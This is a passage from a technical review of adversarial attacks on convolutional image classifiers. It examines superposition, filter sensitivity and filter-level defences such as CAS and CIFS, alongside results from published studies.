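Single filters are practical units because researchers can rank them, replace their feature maps and visualize what activates them one at a time. The ReLU also gives a mathematical reason to prefer them over combinations of filters. In a purely linear network, we could replace two filters with their sum and difference, adjust the next layer to undo the change, and get the same outputs. A ReLU between the layers prevents this. If two filters output 3 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Their sum and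 difference are 2 and 4, which the ReLU doesn't change, so the next layer would recover 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a layer has a "privileged basis". They expect this to encourage, but not guarantee, a match between single filters and the network's features, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Many filters in the early layers of InceptionV1 do correspond to one clear feature.

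*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that single units match meaningful concepts better than random combinations of units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) concludes that observing and manipulating units can reveal the structure of what a network has learned, but notes that its method relies on understandable units emerging during training. The best evidence about attacks comes from interventions. Inserting three attacked first-layer maps could ruin a ResNet-20's accuracy, and removing ten late filters more than doubled another ResNet's accuracy under a strong attack.

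In the paper that introduced adversarial examples, however, Szegedy and colleagues found no distinction between single units in the high layers and random combinations of them. They suggested that the information lies in the whole space of activations. Filters can match a concept to varying degrees, so single filters could be better units of explanation than random combinations without being the best ones.

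### Filters that respond to several things

A polysemantic filter responds to several unrelated patterns. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit whose generated picture mixed a yellow dog with a bathtub. That unit was in a fully connected layer, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that neurons and other architectural components are not a natural way to divide up a network.

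Polysemantic filters make all the filter-level methods ambiguous. If a filter responds to both birds and scales, an attack can excite it through either pattern. The filter's measured sensitivity would be the same in both cases, a visualization of it might show only the bird, and restoring its activation map from the clean image would undo both effects.

### Three features in two filters

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic units by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A convolutional layer has one dimension per filter at each position. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of filter outputs, and the directions have to overlap.

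Suppose two filters represent three features. Fur has the direction (1, 0), so it raises only the first filter's output. Wheels have the direction (0, 1), and scales have (0.6, 0.8). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each filter's output by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. An image with only scales, at strength 1, produces outputs of 0.6 and 0.8. The reading for scales is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but the readings for fur and wheels are also above zero, at 0.6 and 0.8.

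An attacker can use this interference by adding fur and wheels at a strength of 0.5 each. Both outputs are then 0.5, which gives a reading of 0.7 for scales, although the image contains none. In a larger layer, the overlaps can be much smaller, and a network can filter out weak interference with negative biases. This works on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together.

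Elhage and colleagues compare how much each input feature affects the reading of one feature. Without superposition, the weights are (1, 0, 0, …), and with it they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). If a feature overlaps with 300 others by 0.1 each, the best attack with an ℓ2 budget of r shifts its reading by r × √(1 + 300 × 0.01), or 2r, compared with r without the overlaps. With an ℓ∞ budget of r, the shift is 31r.

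The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compares two arrangements of three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes each class's input in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the overlap is zero and the attack doesn't change its input. If class 3 has (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41 and the attack strongly reduces its input.

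### Superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attacks on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. They varied how often the features were zero, because networks store more features per dimension when features are rarely active together. Under attacks with an ℓ2 size of 10 per cent of the average input's, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

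Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with gradient attacks on 30 networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs also reduced superposition. The evidence is causal for these networks, although changing the sparsity also changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs.

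Stevinson and colleagues instead varied the number of classes and the width of the layer that has to represent them. Their toy networks pick the class with the most evidence in the input. The table shows accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.2.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
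| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that can't explain the whole decline. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1 per cent with eight classes in two. When the layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the true class unchanged.

They also report that PGD perturbations closely match the ones they calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these networks are linear. The gradient of the difference between two class scores is therefore exactly the calculated direction, and PGD would follow it with or without superposition.

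### Tests in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a standard ResNet-18 and three adversarially trained ones. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But robust networks could instead represent fewer features, which would make their activations easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. The experiment also can't show that superposition makes the standard ResNet-18 vulnerable, because it varied robustness, not superposition.

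Stevinson and colleagues could control superposition in one place, a narrow layer they inserted just before the logits, where the classes had to share dimensions. For each class other than the original and the target, they calculated how much its direction overlaps with the direction of the attack, and correlated this overlap with how much the pixel perturbation changed that class's logit. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The table shows results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 2/255.

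| Width of the inserted layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

A convolutional ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened. The overlaps therefore help predict which other classes an attack affects. But part of the high correlation at width 2 is unavoidable. If the class directions were spread evenly around a circle, even a change in a random direction that favours the target over the original class would correlate with the prediction at about 0.64 on average.

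The last column is a problem for the idea that these overlaps cause the vulnerability. As the layer widened, the overlap fell by four fifths, but accuracy under attack barely changed. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy as evidence that vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity. But reducing superposition in this layer also didn't make the network robust, unlike in the toy networks. Overlaps in earlier layers, which they did not control, could still be responsible. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

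### Random filters are vulnerable too

Daniely and Mehalel prove that a convolutional network can be vulnerable without having learned any features. Their theorem covers untrained networks whose weights are drawn from independent normal distributions and whose single output decides between two classes by its sign. It requires a fixed depth, a smooth activation function, and a number of filters that does not grow too much from one layer to the next and is large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of positions.

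Under these conditions, for any input x with d values, each at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The step's length depends on the depth and the activation function but not on d. If most of the input's values are well away from zero, its length ‖x‖ is of order √d, so the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d.

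The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient at x has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 in that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to take it past zero. For example, if the output is 3 and C is 1, a path of length 6 lowers the output by at least 4. A 224 × 224 colour image with typical values of 0.5 has a length of about 194, so this path would be about 3 per cent of the image's length. (The values of a and C are invented. The full proof replaces the path with a single step.)

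Daniely and Mehalel bound how much each random layer can stretch a disturbance in order to show that the gradient changes slowly. They split the layer's large matrix into a small random matrix for each spatial frequency, then use standard results to bound the singular values of each small matrix. Together, these bounds give a bound for the layer.

The filters in each layer of such a network come from the same distribution, and none has learned to detect features such as fur or wheels. The attack works by adding up small effects across the whole network, so a network can be vulnerable without special filters or learned features in superposition.

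Learned filters may still matter in a trained network. A random network's answers are arbitrary, but training moves outputs away from the decision boundary and gives filters different roles, so an attack may have to act through particular filters. The theorem suggests ranking the filters of an untrained copy of the network by sensitivity as a control. If a few filters also stand out there, training is not needed to explain why some filters change more than others.

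### Attacks aimed at one neuron

Suri and Evans built attacks that each target a single neuron just before the logits. For each neuron, they find the smallest change to its output that causes a misclassification, which is their sensitivity measure, and calculate the logits this change would produce. They then search for a perturbed image whose logits are as close to these as possible. To attack several neurons, they run a separate attack for each and count a success if any works. The table gives success rates on standard networks.

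| Network and budget | PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One neuron is enough to guide a successful attack on nearly every ImageNet image, but this is weaker evidence for the filter view than it first seems. The attack's objective compares only the network's outputs, so any combination of neurons that produces similar logits will do, whether or not the chosen neuron changes. The neuron supplies a target, which the attack may reach through other neurons.

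The VGG-19 results also suggest that many neurons work about equally well for attacks. If each attack had an independent 34.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed on 81 per cent of images, one of eight on 96 per cent and one of 16 on 99.9 per cent. The measured rates are close to these figures, although real attacks on the same image are unlikely to be fully independent.

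In adversarially trained networks, attacks did become less successful as the required change grew, so the measure has some predictive value. The pattern held for only about the first 400 of the 512 neurons. The remaining neurons hardly vary between images, and probably no image could change them by the required amount. Attacks aimed at them still found adversarial examples, which must have worked mainly through other neurons.

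Suri and Evans also found that removing the most sensitive 20 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. The sensitive neurons evidently matter for classification, but removing them did not make the network harder to attack.

### Telling filters and directions apart

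A direct test would restore clean values in one layer of an attacked network, either in a few filters or along a few directions. Restoring a direction means resetting the activations to their clean value along that direction and leaving the rest as the attack made them. In the example with 100 filters, restoring ten filters removes only 1 of the 10 points that the wrong class gained, while restoring the one direction in which all 100 filters rise together removes all 10.

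The researchers could compare single filters with directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. They could select the ten filters and the ten directions that restore the most correct answers on one set of images, then test them on a second set. Separate sets are needed because the direction of the change an attack causes will always undo that attack completely. Ten random directions would provide a baseline, and the comparison should account for how much of the disturbance each group of filters or directions removes. If the ten filters worked about as well as the ten learned directions, and much better than the random ones, single filters would be adequate units. If only the learned directions worked, rankings of filters would miss much of how the attack operates.

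Such a test needs an autoencoder that preserves the effect of the attack. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in a large vision transformer by replacing the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In three of the four layers they tested, the network still classified 99 per cent of clean images correctly and at most 2 per cent of attacked ones. In the last layer, it classified 86 per cent of clean images and 11 per cent of attacked ones correctly. Autoencoders are still less common for image networks than for language models, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*.

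Directions may also be imperfect units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up the activations in one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. The comparison would therefore have to cover several attack budgets.

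## What happens to these filters when a network is made more robust?

If disrupted filters cause adversarial errors, networks that resist attacks should have steadier filters, and steadying the filters of a vulnerable network should make it more robust. Researchers can test the first prediction on adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images without targeting particular filters. To test the second, they have built defences that repair, stabilise or suppress chosen filters.

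### Thresholds in the first layer

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on handwritten digits. This training reduced its first layer to a few filters that pass on only pixel values above a threshold.

Suppose such a filter copies each pixel and subtracts 0.3, and a ReLU follows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the output stays at zero. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 still changes the output from 0.7 to 0.4. The threshold therefore removes the noise from the black background, which makes up most of a digit image. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so a threshold should remove less noise from them.

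Similar filters nevertheless appear in networks for small photographs. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 robust networks with standard networks of the same 13 designs. The first layers of the standard networks contained the usual variety of filters, but in almost all the robust networks, many first-layer filters computed only a weighted sum of the three colour values at a single pixel. Such a filter treats all spatial frequencies alike, so unlike an edge filter, it can't amplify fine noise relative to coarser image content.

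Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters also act as thresholds when combined with a ReLU. As evidence, they show the maps that several such filters produce for a clean and an attacked picture of a cat. The difference between the two maps vanishes in whole regions, such as the cat or the background, depending on the filter. The maps all come from one robust network, a WideResNet-34-10, and there is no comparison with random noise, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how much of the network's robustness depends on thresholding.

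### Changes at other depths

The 71 networks contain about 616 million three-by-three slices of weights, one for every pair of a filter and an input map. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each slice by its largest weight, then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation between slices. One pattern accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the standard networks, while the variation in the robust networks was spread more evenly over the nine possible patterns.

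They also compared three properties of each layer:

- Sparsity is the share of slices whose largest weight is at most 1 per cent of the largest weight in the layer. These slices contribute almost nothing.
- Diversity is −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ, where aᵢ is pattern i's share of the variation. It is 0 if all slices vary along one pattern and 0.954 if all nine patterns contribute equally, as they do in random weights.
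- Orthogonality compares whole filters. It is 1 if all the filters in a layer are at right angles to one another, and 0 if they are parallel and produce the same map at different scales.

On these measures, the robust networks had fewer near-zero slices, more diverse patterns and less redundant filters. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the filter shapes of robust and standard networks differed most in the first layer and in the last fifth of the network. Many late filters in the standard networks resembled simple blurs, while those in the robust networks had more complex shapes.

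But the differences shrink on larger datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper measured the gap between robust and standard filters with a weighted divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure leaves out the first layer, whose filters are larger than three by three, and covers smaller networks. Still, it suggests that a network can become much more robust while most of its filters hardly change shape. Standard ImageNet networks also scored well on diversity and sparsity without being robust, so Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that scoring well on these measures is not enough to make a network robust.

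The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some of the robust networks were also trained on extra data that their standard counterparts weren't. Each slice was divided by its largest weight, so the analysis of shapes can't show whether robust networks have filters with the smaller ℓ1 norms that Borkar and colleagues hoped for.

### Steadier feature maps

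Zhang and colleagues measured the filters' responses rather than their weights. They trained a second VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using equal numbers of clean images and images attacked by PGD with a budget of 8/255. This network classified 85.1 per cent of clean images correctly, six percentage points fewer than the standard network. On images attacked with the full budget, its accuracy was 37.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the standard network. Training on attacks also improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, which the training had not included. Under the strongest noise, accuracy was 79.5 per cent, about twice that of the standard network.

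In the plotted layers, sensitivity to PGD was lower across all the filters of the adversarially trained network. An Inception-v3 and a ResNet-18 gave the same result. Relative sensitivity was also lower, so smaller activations alone don't explain the drop.

The first prediction therefore holds, but it is a weak test of the diagnosis, because any network whose classifications hold up under attack must have fairly steady late features, whatever made it vulnerable before. Sensitivity also fell everywhere, and the most sensitive tenth of the filters still stood out from the rest. If a few filters had been the main weakness, one might have expected training to steady mostly those.

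### Stabilising the most sensitive filters

To test whether steadier filters cause robustness, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training. For each pair of a clean image and its attacked version, the training minimises

loss on attacked images + λ Σ s,

where s is a filter's sensitivity on that pair. The sum runs over the most sensitive tenth of the filters in each chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the VGG-16, the best results came from penalising convolutions 8 to 13 with λ = 5.

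They also penalised all the filters in these layers, and a random tenth. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| With penalty on a random tenth | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% |
| With penalty on all filters | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| With penalty on the most sensitive tenth | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% |

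The run that penalized a random tenth of the filters is a useful control for the added training. Those filters change less under attack, so the penalty on them is small and the run mostly measures the effect of the rest of the procedure. Accuracy under PGD fell slightly in that run, so the gain of 2.2 percentage points in the run that penalized the sensitive filters probably comes from making those filters more stable.

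The comparison with penalising all filters is less clear, because penalising ten times as many filters with the same λ makes the total penalty larger, and Zhang and colleagues don't report adjusting λ for this. With a smaller λ, penalising all filters might have worked just as well. Any set of filters with the same total disturbance might also work, whether or not it included the most sensitive ones.

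Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of the first seven convolutions fixed during this training, and the filters there stayed highly sensitive. Yet the network resisted attacks slightly better than one trained adversarially from start to finish. A network evidently doesn't need steady early filters to be this robust, because its later layers can learn to tolerate the disturbance that the early filters pass on.

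The penalty adds nothing to the finished network, so an ordinary white-box attack uses everything an attacker could know. But the attacks were fairly weak, as PGD took at most ten steps and Zhang and colleagues did not test the network with AutoAttack. Two black-box attacks succeeded less often than PGD, so there was no sign that training had merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. On 200 ImageNet classes, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 11.4 to 13.0 per cent.

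### Repairing half of the maps

Borkar and colleagues left the original network unchanged and inserted small trained networks called regeneration units. Each unit repairs the half of a layer's feature maps whose filters have the largest ℓ1 norms, without altering the other half.

Each unit consists of a one-by-one convolution, two three-by-three convolutions and another one-by-one convolution, with a shortcut from its input to its output. Training adjusts only the units, using the ordinary classification loss on clean and attacked images. The units can therefore make any change that helps the classifier, even if the result differs from the clean map.

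To train them, Borkar and colleagues needed many universal perturbations, which are slow to compute. They started with 25 and mixed them into 2,000 new ones. Each mixture v begins at zero and repeatedly takes in a randomly chosen original u with a random weight α between 0 and 1:

v ← αu + (1 − α)v.

The mixing stops when the ℓ2 norm of v passes a set threshold. A weighted average can't exceed the largest change in the originals, so every mixture stays within their ℓ∞ budget.

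Two units were enough for GoogLeNet, while VGG-16 did best with six and slightly worse with more. Borkar and colleagues therefore used at most six units per network. The table shows accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images under universal perturbations with a budget of 10/255.

| Network | Clean images, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% |
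| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% |

This defence doesn't need the clean image, unlike the earlier test in which Borkar and colleagues masked the noise in half the maps. It also worked against six other kinds of universal attack that were not used to train the units.

These attacks targeted the undefended network. Borkar and colleagues also trained the units further on perturbations computed against the defence itself, then gave the attacker full access to the units. A universal perturbation for CaffeNet changed the predicted label on at most 42 per cent of images in this test, compared with about 90 per cent without the defence. In a similar test with another universal attack, ResNet-152 kept an accuracy of 73.1 per cent.

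Much of the gain therefore remained against universal perturbations made by an attacker who knew the defence. Borkar and colleagues did not test an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image, which allows far more freedom, and they did not use AutoAttack.

It is also unclear whether the choice of filters mattered. The original weights stayed fixed, so the improvement must come from the regeneration units, but units attached to a random half of the maps might have worked too. One comparison suggests that selecting filters is not essential. Adversarially training the whole ResNet-152 on shared perturbations reached 72.7 per cent under the same attack, according to the paper that introduced the method, almost the same as the 73.1 per cent with regeneration units.

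### Does an attack spread activation over more filters?

Two other defences start from the last convolutional layer. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) averaged each filter's map in that layer into one number. In standard versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, images perturbed with PGD produced higher averages than clean images.

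In the ResNet-18, a filter counted as active when its average output exceeded 1 per cent of the largest average in the layer. Clean images of one class activated some filters almost every time and others rarely. The attack activated the frequently used filters less often and the rarely used ones more often, which spread activation more evenly across the layer. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in activation size between clean and attacked images, but attacked images still activated many of the rarely used filters.

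The more even spread may partly result from combining images that the attack pushed towards different classes. Suppose each of ten classes activates its own 50 filters. Clean images of planes then all activate the same 50. If an attack pushes these images towards the other nine classes equally often, each of the other 450 filters is active on about a ninth of the attacked images. Activation looks evenly spread, although each image still activates only 50 filters. Counting active filters image by image would avoid this problem. Gorton and Lewis counted this way, though with sparse-autoencoder features, and found more features active under PGD.

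In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the filters by their weights for the correct class instead of by how often they were active. In a standard ResNet-18, clean images mostly activated filters that support the correct class, and attacked images activated filters that count against it. This nearly restates the classification error, because the filters are so close to the output. The result for the adversarially trained network is more informative. About 150 filters that count against the correct class were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggested a target for further defence.

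### Suppressing filters by predicted class

Bai and colleagues tried to reduce the activation of rarely used filters with a method called channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS). They attached a small extra classifier to a late layer. It takes the average of each filter's map as input and has one weight for every filter and class. The network then multiplies each map by the filter's weight for one class before passing it on. That class is the correct one during training and the one the extra classifier predicts on new images.

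If a filter has a weight of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", its map passes almost unchanged when the extra classifier predicts "cat" and nearly disappears when it predicts "dog". The defence therefore depends on the extra classifier being right, because an attacker who fools it can make the network suppress the filters that support the correct answer.

With adversarial training alone, a ResNet-18 classified 46.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Adding CAS raised this to 48.9 per cent. The additional training doesn't explain the gain, because a version that Bai and colleagues trained with the extra classifier but without multiplying the maps reached only 44.2 per cent.

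The black-box results for CAS should have raised doubts about the gain itself. Under the NAttack attack, the ordinary adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 45.1 per cent, close to its accuracy under PGD. With CAS, accuracy under NAttack was 83.3 per cent, even though PGD had already found adversarial versions of about half of the images within the budget. NAttack must have missed most of these, so the high accuracy is not evidence that they are rare.

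Yan and colleagues retested CAS with an attacker who can choose how much to target the final answer versus the extra classifiers. They inserted CAS into one copy of their own adversarially trained ResNet-18 and their alternative, CIFS, into another. Both defences acted on two layers. The table shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The same network without either defence scored 46.6 per cent.

| What the attack targets | With CAS | With CIFS |
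|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.5% | 52.6% |
| Final answer and both extra classifiers | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| First extra classifier only | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Second extra classifier only | 87.9% | 52.3% |

When the attack targeted only the final answer, the network with CAS was more accurate than on clean images, where it scored 86.7 per cent. The attack's gradients were clearly useless, likely in part because CAS switches between sets of weights when the predicted class changes, and gradients don't capture that switch. With a combined target, similar to the one Bai and colleagues used, CAS still seemed to raise accuracy by about three percentage points. When the attack concentrated on the first extra classifier, accuracy fell below that of the undefended network.

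Yan and colleagues had an interest in finding CAS weaker than their own method, but a successful attack still proves that the adversarial images exist. CAS also did not help against a version of AutoAttack consisting of Auto-PGD and a black-box attack. On 2,000 images, accuracy under this attack was 42.7 per cent with CAS and 44.0 per cent without it.

### Weighting filters by their relevance

CIFS, short for channel-wise importance-based feature selection, also uses an extra classifier at each chosen layer. It calculates how much the sum of the two highest logits would rise if all the values in a filter's map rose slightly. This gradient is the filter's relevance, gᵢ. CIFS then multiplies the filter's map by

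mᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ).

For three filters with relevances of 2, 0 and −2, the multipliers are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The first filter's map passes almost unchanged, and the third filter's map, which counts against both leading classes, nearly vanishes.

Using two classes makes the defence less dependent on the extra classifier's first guess. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.6 per cent of images, and first or second for 71.7 per cent. When Yan and colleagues based the relevances on the top class alone, accuracy was 47.2 per cent, hardly better than without CIFS. With two classes it was 51.2 per cent, and with three it was 49.9 per cent. These versions add the same parts to the network and differ only in how they weight the filters, so the weighting affects accuracy.

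CIFS also resisted stronger attacks better than CAS. Its accuracy stayed above that of the undefended network whichever part the attacker targeted. Under the version of AutoAttack used on CAS, it raised accuracy from 44.0 to 46.2 per cent for the ResNet-18 and from 47.2 to 49.8 per cent for a larger WideResNet-28-10. With 2,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a single gain of this size is not conclusive. A third test, on photographs of house numbers, also showed a gain.

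Most of the gain seems to come from less overfitting. During adversarial training, accuracy on new attacked images usually peaks and then declines as the network adapts too closely to its training images. The table compares accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at its peak and at the end of training. It also includes two variants of adversarial training. FAT starts with milder attacks, and TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against keeping predictions stable under attack.

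| Network and training | Without CIFS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, end of training | 44.7% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, best point | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, best point | 54.2% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-18 with FAT | 45.4% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with TRADES | 48.8% | 43.7% |

Stopping the ResNet-18's training at the right time would have worked nearly as well as CIFS. In the larger network, CIFS lowered the best accuracy by about two points, and with TRADES it lowered accuracy by five. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces overfitting by switching off redundant filters, and that this also reduces the network's capacity. If so, CIFS helps by regularizing the network in general, and its results are not good evidence that filters opposed to the correct class are a special weakness.

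*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) proposes scaling each value in a filter's activation map separately instead of multiplying the whole map by one factor.

### How these defences compare with other robust networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Gavrikov and Keuper took their 71 networks from it in 2022. The table shows the averages.

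| Dataset and budget | Standard networks, clean | Robust networks, clean | Robust networks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% |

The average of 56.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 is well above the 46.2 and 49.8 per cent that Yan and colleagues report for CIFS. The comparison is rough because many of the listed networks are larger or were trained on additional data.

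None of the 71 networks came from the papers that introduced regeneration units, the penalty on sensitive filters, CAS or CIFS. The methods used for these networks included extra or artificially generated training images, changes to the loss, small perturbations of the weights during training, and pruning. So in 2022, networks could reach the leaderboard without targeting filters in any of these four ways. These figures are too old to show how robust the best convolutional networks of 2025 and 2026 are, or whether any of them use such a method.
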